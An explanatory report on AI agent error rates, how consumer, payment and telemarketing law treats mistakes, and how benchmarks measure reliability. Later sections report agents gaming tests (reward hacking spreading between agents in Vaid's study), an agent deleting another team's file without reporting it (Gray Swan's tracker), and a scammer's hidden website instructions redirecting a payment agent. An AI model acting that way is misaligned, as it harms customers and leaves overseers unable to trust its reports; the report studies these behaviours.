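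The trading and payment limits work because they count a clearly defined event over a fixed period, impose stronger consequences as the count or the delay grows, and make someone pay. The events can also be detected without inspecting the model, since a trading loss appears in the bank's accounts and a customer who wants $80 back has a good reason to report the payment.

Fines and fees are often charged to a party other than the one that made the mistake. Nacha fines the bank that sends a company's debits, and Visa charges fees to acquirers as well as merchants. This gives banks and payment companies a reason to watch their clients, and they can cut off a client that performs badly. If an agent causes the problem, its developer may pay nothing unless the developer's contract with the client requires it.

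Some agent failures fit this approach much better than others:

| Agent's failure | Who would notice | Can an outside count find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a debit to a closed account | The receiving bank | Yes, almost always |
| Pays the same invoice twice and reverses one payment | The company and its bank | Yes, if the bank records reversals |
| Charges a customer who has cancelled | The customer, on a statement | Mostly |
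| Refuses a refund that is due | A customer who knows the policy | Only partly |
| Recommends an unsuitable investment | Perhaps nobody for years | Rarely |

Even a count of disputed payments understates failures. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 debits in two months and 1,000 of them are unauthorised, but only 400 customers notice and complain to their banks. The return rate is 0.4%, which is within Nacha's limit, but the true failure rate is 1%. A company could lower the return rate by fixing the agent or by making its charges harder to recognise on a statement, and nobody could tell from the rate alone which it had done.

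In financial advice, the gap between the complaint rate and the failure rate can be far larger. If an agent recommends an unsuitable fund to 2,000 of 10,000 customers and 20 of them complain, the complaint rate is 0.2% and the failure rate is 20%. Many of the other 1,980 may never learn that a cheaper or safer fund would have suited them better, especially if markets rise.

A firm can still estimate how often its agent gives bad advice by having qualified advisers review a random sample against a written standard. But the firm has to pay for a review whose results could embarrass it, and it usually chooses the reviewers. Advisers are also more likely to disagree about whether a fund was suitable than banks are about whether an account is closed.

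## What consumer law requires when a customer service agent is wrong

If a company misleads a customer, that customer usually has a claim, however many other customers got the right answer. Suppose a shop's refund agent decides 200,000 requests a year and gets 99.5% of them right. If each of its 1,000 errors denies a customer a £20 refund, the shop still owes those customers £20,000 in total, because each customer's right to a refund depends on what they bought, not on the agent's accuracy.

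How much this discourages mistakes depends on how many people complain. If only one in ten of those customers complains, the shop pays £2,000 and keeps £18,000. Consumer law therefore relies on regulators as well as individual claims. A few rules tolerate some error, by allowing a fixed percentage or excusing companies that took reasonable care.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount six days after the conversation. The airline later admitted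 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the difference.

Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims body. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

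The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

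A chatbot's overall accuracy could matter when a tribunal decides whether the company was careless. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it had little chance of showing it had taken care. A company that had tested its chatbot's answers against its policies and promptly corrected mistakes might have a better defence. But many consumer claims don't require proof of carelessness. If a British shop sells a faulty kettle, the customer has a statutory right to a remedy, however carefully the shop tested its refund agent.

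*Moffatt* is also a fairly weak precedent. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it never produced. But a German court rejected similar defences in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that the court did not accept the arguments that users can check the facts themselves or that they know not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. A search summary isn't customer service, but the ruling suggests that a notice saying "AI can make mistakes" may protect companies less than they hope.

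Customers have even less reason to doubt a company's own support channel. *Courts to Companies*, from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, points out that a policy invented by a chatbot there looks just like a real one to the customer and to the court that later reviews it.

### The CMA's guidance on AI agents

In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A shop that buys a refund agent from a software company can try to recover its losses under their contract, but it can't send its customers to the software company instead.

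The guidance recommends four steps:

- Tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and don't exaggerate what the AI can do.
- Train the agent to respect customers' legal and contractual rights, and test it before use.
- Monitor whether it gives the right results and complies with the law.
- Correct it quickly when something goes wrong, for example by changing its prompts or workflow.

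The CMA asks for "a human in the loop" to monitor the agent by actively checking that its decisions are correct. As the OCC uses that phrase, a person would have to approve every refund. The CMA seems to use it more loosely, since in its own refund example it asks only that someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges with customers.

A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a shop with a turnover of £50 million, the maximum is £5 million, or 250 times the £20,000 it owes in the refund example. A fine close to that size would give the shop a strong reason to look for the customers who never complained. The guidance does not specify how many mistakes would lead to a fine, and following the four steps does not guarantee that a business will escape one. But a business that had monitored its agent and fixed it within days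 would be in a much better position than one that had ignored complaints for months.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that businesses cannot abdicate responsibility when their AI agents go wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

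### California's right to reach a person

California's AB 578, which has applied to food delivery platforms since January 2026, limits how long a customer can be stuck with an automated system but doesn't limit how often that system may be wrong. If a meal never arrives, the platform must refund the original payment method instead of offering app credit, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. Platforms can still use automation for complaints, but Customer Experience Dive reports that they must promptly connect customers to a person when the automation can't solve the problem.

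A broader law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires consumer businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose their customer service chatbots, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. When a customer asks for a person, the business must try to provide one within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Penalties can reach $10,000, but only public prosecutors can enforce the law, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

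The 15-minute figure came from bargaining. GovTech reports that the bill's author wanted five minutes and lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. No one seems to have based the figure on how much harm a longer wait does.

The time limit won't help a customer who believes a wrong answer. Moffatt had no reason to ask to speak to a person about the 90-day rule, because the chatbot's reply seemed complete.

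### The 3% allowance for abandoned calls

US telemarketing rules do tolerate a fixed error rate. Telemarketers use predictive diallers, which call several people at once on the assumption that some won't answer. If too many do, somebody picks up the phone and hears silence. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule treats a call as abandoned if no sales representative is on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. Abandoning calls is illegal, but the FTC will not act against a telemarketer that meets four conditions:

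1. It abandons no more than 3% of the calls that a person answers.
2. It lets the phone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings.
3. It plays a recorded message with the seller's name and number when no representative is free.
4. It keeps records showing that it complied.

The 3% limit on abandoned calls excludes calls that reach an answering machine. If a dialler makes 10,000 calls and people answer 2,000, it may abandon up to 60 calls, not 300.

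The measurement period matters too. The rule originally applied the 3% limit to each day, which in effect prevented telemarketers with small calling lists from using predictive diallers. In 2008 the FTC changed the period to 30 days, or the length of the campaign if shorter. A telemarketer that averages 2% and reaches 100 people a day would exceed 3% by chance on about one day in seven, but almost never over a month of 3,000 calls.

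Telemarketers also have to measure each campaign separately. If a company reached 100,000 people in one campaign and abandoned 1% of the calls, then reached 10,000 in another and abandoned 15%, its overall rate would be only about 2.3%. In a 2012 order, the Federal Communications Commission adopted the same approach in its own telemarketing rules to discourage intrusive campaigns. A company could apply this to a customer service agent by measuring refunds, cancellations and billing questions separately, so that thousands of easy questions about opening hours don't hide a high failure rate on refunds.

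The 3% allowance for abandoned calls works because the harm is small and similar each time, and because the dialler can't avoid it completely without leaving staff idle. The allowance covers only abandoned calls, so a telemarketer that lies to 1% of the people it reaches can't use it as a defence.

### Reasonable procedures in credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows for some errors but doesn't set an acceptable error rate. It requires US companies that compile credit reports to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A consumer who sues over a wrong report generally has to show that the company's procedures were unreasonable, because an error alone does not break this rule.

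Suppose an AI agent compiles reports for landlords and adds a stranger's eviction to Maria Garcia's file. If the agent matched court records by name alone, the company would struggle to defend its procedures, because many people share that name and checking a date of birth is easy. If the agent matched the name, date of birth and address, but a court clerk had mistakenly entered Garcia's details on the stranger's record, the company would have a much better case.

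The act also lets people get individual errors corrected. Garcia can dispute the eviction, and the company generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. That duty applies even if the company's procedures were good enough to excuse the original error.

The standard for what is "reasonable" can also rise over time. If agents that compare several records become cheap and reliable, a company will find it harder to justify a cruder method that it could once defend. The 3% telemarketing allowance, by contrast, stays the same until a regulator changes it.

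### Errors in electronic payments

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, requires US banks to investigate errors in electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It covers debit cards and bank transfers but not business accounts. The errors include unauthorised and incorrect transfers, according to the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026).

| Step | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
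| The customer reports the error | 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it |
| The bank investigates | 10 business days |
| The bank takes longer, after provisionally crediting the account | 45 days, or 90 for some payments, such as debit card purchases in shops |
| The bank reports its findings | 3 business days after it finishes |
| The bank corrects a confirmed error | 1 business day after confirming it |

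The regulation also limits how much a customer can lose to unauthorised transfers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives typical limits of $50 for credit cards, which come under a separate regulation, and up to $500 for electronic transfers. If a thief steals a debit card and takes $900, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft loses no more than $50. A customer who waits longer can lose up to $500. These limits do not cover transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

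These rules apply whether the bank uses people or software. If the bank's agent sends $300 to the wrong account, the bank has to put the money back. If another agent handles the dispute and wrongly rejects the claim, the bank still owes the $300 and has also failed to resolve the error properly. The regulation makes no allowance for wrong decisions, and a dispute agent that is right 99% of the time would make 1,000 of them on 100,000 claims.

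### When the customer's own agent makes the payment

The rules are much less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, argues that this definition was designed for cases where a consumer either authorised a payment or did not. An AI agent can have permission to buy a flight but choose one that the permission did not cover.

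Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) regards the law on disputes between customers and their banks as largely settled. A customer who gives an agent their credentials is responsible for the payments it makes, even those that exceed their instructions, unless the customer had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin thinks the greater legal risk lies in disputes between customers and the companies whose agents make the payments.

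One objection is that the regulation refers to a "person" with access to the account, and software is not a person. But if the agent is merely a tool, a court could treat its payment as the customer's own, and the customer would still bear the loss. Goodwin's view therefore seems fairly strong for simple overspending, but less so in other cases:

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
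| An agent with a $100 budget spends $400 | The customer, on Goodwin's reading |
| The customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, but it accepts another | The bank |
| A scammer hides instructions on a website, and the agent sends the scammer $400 | Unclear, because the customer gave access to the agent but not to the scammer |
| The agent enters the wrong account number | Unclear. The customer could call the transfer "incorrect", but the bank followed the instruction it received |

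For credit cards, the test also considers "implied or apparent authority". Nobody has tested that phrase on AI agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E. In remarks published by Rep. Foster's office, a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, told lawmakers that people were only beginning to investigate such questions.

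Some banks have already set rules for AI agents that make payments for customers. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, describes terms that Wells Fargo introduced on 24 November. If a customer gives an AI agent login details or permission to make transactions, the bank will treat the agent's payments as approved, even if the agent misunderstands the customer or exceeds its limits. Wells Fargo says it has no duty to check what the customer allowed. Citibank also treats agents' transactions as approved by the customer, while JPMorgan Chase has blocked outside agents that log in with customers' credentials. PNC has restricted payments by unauthorised agents.

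The Wells Fargo terms make an exception for statutory consumer protections, as they must, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers waive their rights under it. The terms therefore matter most where the law is unclear. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the disputes to reach court.

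Banks have a reasonable argument for not bearing the whole loss because, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. But customers can't test an agent on thousands of purchases before trusting it with their money, as its developer can. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants developers to take direct responsibility for accidents. His bank would benefit from that, but he is right that developers can do the most to reduce the failure rate. They will have less reason to do so if customers bear the losses.

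### Accuracy claims and the Workado case

No general US rule sets a minimum accuracy for AI products, but a company that advertises an accuracy figure needs evidence for it. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text that it advertised as more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In testing, the tool was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, little better than chance.

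The FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order against Workado. The company may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order does not require the detector to reach 98% accuracy or any other figure, so Workado could apparently keep selling the same tool if it described its performance honestly.

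The case shows why a product's accuracy has to be measured on the kind of work it will do. A supplier might test a customer service agent on 1,000 simple questions about delivery times and find that it answers 98% correctly. Advertising "98% accuracy" to a shop that wants the agent to decide refunds would repeat Workado's alleged mistake.

### What customer service metrics miss

Companies usually judge customer service agents by measures that don't directly count wrong answers:

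| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Conversations the agent closes without a person | A customer who believes a wrong answer counts as resolved |
| Quality score | Marks from reviewers on a sample of conversations | Good manners can make up for a wrong answer |
| Escalation rate | Conversations the agent hands to a person | It falls if the company makes people hard to reach |
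| Repeat contact rate | Customers who return with the same problem within a set time | Customers who give up, or never notice the mistake, don't return |

Moffatt's conversation would probably have counted as resolved, since the chatbot answered the question and Moffatt booked a flight. Moffatt applied for the refund six days later, so a seven-day measure of repeat contact could have detected the problem, but only if Air Canada had linked the refund form to the chat.

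A wrong answer can get a high quality score if reviewers mark mostly other things. If a checklist gives 20 points each for greeting, tone, clarity, speed and correctness, a polite, clear and prompt refusal of a valid refund can score 80 out of 100. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has more demanding principles for AI financial products. It expects answers to be factually correct, reasonably consistent when different users ask similar questions, and little or no worse in long conversations. A company could check a refund agent for all of these too.

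The following example uses illustrative figures to compare two agents that each handle 1,000 refund requests. We assume that staff get 2% of escalated cases wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated to staff | 50 | 200 |
| Requests the agent closes | 950 | 800 |
| Resolution rate | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 95 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions by staff | 1 | 4 |
| Total wrong decisions | 96 | 12 |

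Agent A has the better resolution rate but makes eight times as many wrong decisions. Its average quality score could still look excellent. If every correct decision scores 100 on the checklist and every wrong one scores 80, Agent A averages 98.

The shop might still prefer Agent A. Suppose each escalation costs £5 in staff time, each wrong decision costs a customer £20, and one in five of those customers complains and gets the money back. Agent A costs the shop £250 in staff time and about £380 in refunds, or £630 in total. Agent B costs £1,000 in staff time and about £50 in refunds, or £1,050 in total. If the shop also counted the losses of customers who never complain, Agent A would cost £2,170 and Agent B £1,240.

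A blind review would reveal those losses. In a random sample of 200 closed requests, experienced staff would find about 20 mistakes by Agent A and two by Agent B.

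## How errors accumulate over a task of many steps

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail a large share of its tasks, because a task can have many steps and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. To settle a refund request, for example, an agent may have to find the order, check the customer's identity, read the returns policy, work out the amount and send the money.

### From step success to task success

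Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake. It completes a task of n steps only if every step succeeds:

task success = p^n

At 99% per step, an agent completes a 20-step task 0.99^20 of the time, or 81.8%. The table gives other combinations.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
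| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

By the same formula, an agent needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/20) per step to complete 99% of 20-step tasks. That is about 99.95%, or one error in 2,000 steps.

When errors are rare, the task failure rate is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the failure rate per step. Halving the number of steps that can go wrong therefore nearly halves the failures. This is a good reason to have ordinary software handle arithmetic and fixed rules, as UpDoc does with its insulin calculator, so the AI model has fewer steps to get wrong.

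### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula is too pessimistic about an agent that can correct itself. If a search finds no order, for example, the agent can ask the customer to repeat the order number. Suppose it repairs a share r of its errors before they affect the result. A step then goes wrong for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes:

task success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

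For 20 steps at 99% each, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Task success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 96.1% |
| 95% | 99.0% |

Repairing 95% of errors has the same effect as making one-twentieth as many. Better recovery from errors seems to explain some of the progress in agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed the models' success at longer software tasks mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

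In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) made agents' tools fail, for example by timing out, and measured how often the agents recovered. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%), but the samples are small enough that the difference could be chance.

These rates probably overstate how well agents repair their own mistakes. A tool that times out usually returns an error message, but an agent that refunds £80 instead of £8 may get a message that the payment succeeded.

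Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right before checking, and its checks repair 80% of its mistakes. Its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right is then 96.1%. If the checks also spoil 0.5% of the correct steps, that chance falls to 87.0%. If they spoil more than about 0.8% of the correct steps, the agent would do better without them.

### Why steps are often not independent

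An agent tends to make several mistakes on the same hard request. Suppose 90% of a shop's requests are ordinary, and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right. The other 10% involve something awkward, such as a gift card and a partial return, and it gets only 91% of those steps right. Its average is still 99% per step. If every step had that same chance of success, the agent would complete 81.8% of 20-step requests. It actually completes about 90%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer requests. Neither average shows that the agent completes 98% of the ordinary requests but only 15% of the awkward ones.

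METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, the agent would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

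Errors within one task are linked too. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file may then check the wrong order, correctly apply the policy to it and refund the wrong person. The simple formula already counts this task as a failure after the first mistake, so the later ones don't change the failure rate. But they can make the failure more severe and harder to repair, because each step is consistent with the one before. An agent that has misread the returns policy will check its work against that misreading.

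### Average success and pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of consistency called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. It is much stricter than pass@k, which usually means the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task has a pass@8 of 99.9% but a pass^8 of 1.7%.

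To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Testers estimate an agent's pass^k on a task as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If the agent succeeds in four out of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 is 60%. The testers then average the estimates over all the tasks. *CAST* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use tools, reports results this way.

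Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose testers give both of these agents the same 100 tasks:

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each task | 90% on all 100 | 100% on 90 tasks, 0% on ten |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic agent's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, which averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that always gets the same result on a task scores 1 on it, even if that result is wrong.

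Both agents will fail on about 100 of 1,000 requests if customers send the same mix of tasks, so pass^k doesn't improve an estimate of total failures, but it helps a company decide how to handle them. The shop could send the ten tasks that the consistent agent fails to staff, and the agent would complete the other 90 without failures. With the erratic agent, the shop would have to check every answer or find another way to tell which ones are wrong.

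But until the shop finds those ten tasks, the consistent agent is worse for the customers who need those tasks done. If it can't handle gift cards, a customer who paid with one will get a wrong answer every time they ask.

### Failures that affect every customer at once

The same yearly failure rate can also come from errors scattered over many days or from a single bad day. Suppose a bank compares two agents that each make a million payments a year, or 4,000 every working day, and each fails on 0.4% of them. One agent's errors are independent and scattered across the year. The other makes no errors except on one day, when a faulty model update makes it send all 4,000 payments to the wrong account.

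| | Scattered errors | One faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the year | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Failures on the worst day | About 30 | 4,000 |
| Time to trace that day's payments, at 100 a day | Less than a day | 40 working days |

If each failure costs £150, both agents do £600,000 of harm. But many of the customers affected by the update will wait weeks for their money, and some will miss rent or wage payments. The average harm per failure is therefore likely to be higher when the failures happen together, even though each payment is the same size.

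If a faulty update that affects many payments at once happens about once in ten years, a bank that measures its agent for only one year will probably miss it. The bank can limit the damage by trying each update on 5% of payments first. If staff found the fault by the end of the day, it would have affected 200 payments instead of 4,000.

A backup agent helps less if it shares the main agent's faults. Suppose two agents each fail on 1% of payments. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 0.01% of payments. If a fifth of each agent's failures come from a fault in the model they share, both fail on about 0.2% of payments, 20 times as many.

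### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work even when they don't share a fault. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled each piece accepted or rejected.

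When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In teams told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The example may have shown them how to pass the test even when its label discouraged cheating. A company could therefore try removing rejected work from the records other agents read, instead of only labelling it.

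Starting with a fresh agent helped more. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record, they cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. New agents given only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. But when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

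In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the 94% figure is not a forecast for refunds or payments. But a payment agent could face a similar situation if it reads a log in which another agent approved a payment without checking the customer's identity. Testing the payment agent alone would not show how it behaves after reading that log.

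### Measured reliability in customer service tasks

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a widely used test of customer service agents. A language model plays a customer, and the agent gets a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct state and its replies contain the necessary information, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on less than half of them, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

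Researchers have since extended the test with a telecom version that gives the simulated customer tools too, so the agent has to guide the customer through fixing a phone. Another extension, τ-trait, adds telehealth and gives the customers different personalities, according to *CAST*.

Some of the failures τ-bench records come from mistakes in the test. One review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, reports that the revised test still contains invalid tasks and that its scoring method overestimates some models. Even one wrong answer key among 165 tasks would give a perfect agent a failure rate of 0.6%, above the 0.5% limit in the refund example.

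Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only the 26 airline tasks that the review had verified, along with 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Over those 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, with moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The models often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded a request. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study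 does not include the latest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is better evidence that accuracy can improve without a similar gain in reliability than of how reliable agents are now.

Gupta also found that the wording of requests affects how often agents fail. Gupta ran 1,280 trials on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. When requests included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through, Gemini's failure rate almost quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%. Customers often write this way, so a company that tests its agent only on tidy requests could badly underestimate how often it will fail.

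The longer tasks also had lower success rates. Without injected faults, the simpler agents completed every scheduling task but only 87.5% of travel tasks. Scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls, and travel tasks took 5.4. This fits the compounding formula, but each area had only five tasks, and the travel tasks may have been harder for reasons other than length.

### Time horizons at 50% and at stricter levels

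METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

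A company would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time, so it needs to know the horizon at a stricter level. The compounding formula gives a rough idea. If errors occur at a constant rate throughout the work, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has these horizons at other levels:

| Success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
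| 99.5% | 7 minutes |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones. It says that measuring those would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the 99.5% horizon grows at the same pace, it could rise from 7 to 14 minutes in seven months or less.

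AI agents can perform considerably worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI published data on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026) in November 2026. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), a difference that a single average for "research tasks" would hide.

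*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed in practice, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends on the extrapolation, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, other evidence also suggests that real work is harder for agents. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave its own work tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee.

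### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An agent can appear to complete a task by cheating, so a simple success rate may count some failures as successes. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

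| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a company's choice of model could affect its failure rate more than any improvement to its prompts. But the rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in Vaid's study, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

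### From a benchmark score to a live failure rate

Benchmarks are most useful for comparisons. A company can run two agents, or two versions of one agent, on the same tasks and see which fails more often and where. If an update lowers the success rate from 95% to 85%, the company has good reason to delay it, even if neither figure matches the rate in live service.

An agent's failure rate on a benchmark may not match its live rate at a company, partly because the two involve different mixes of tasks. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of address changes and 10% of disputed refunds. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 5.5%. If 95% of the company's requests are address changes and the rest are disputed refunds, its live rate will be about 1.45%. The company can correct for this by weighting the failure rate for each kind of task by that task's share of its own requests,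 provided the benchmark reports those rates separately.

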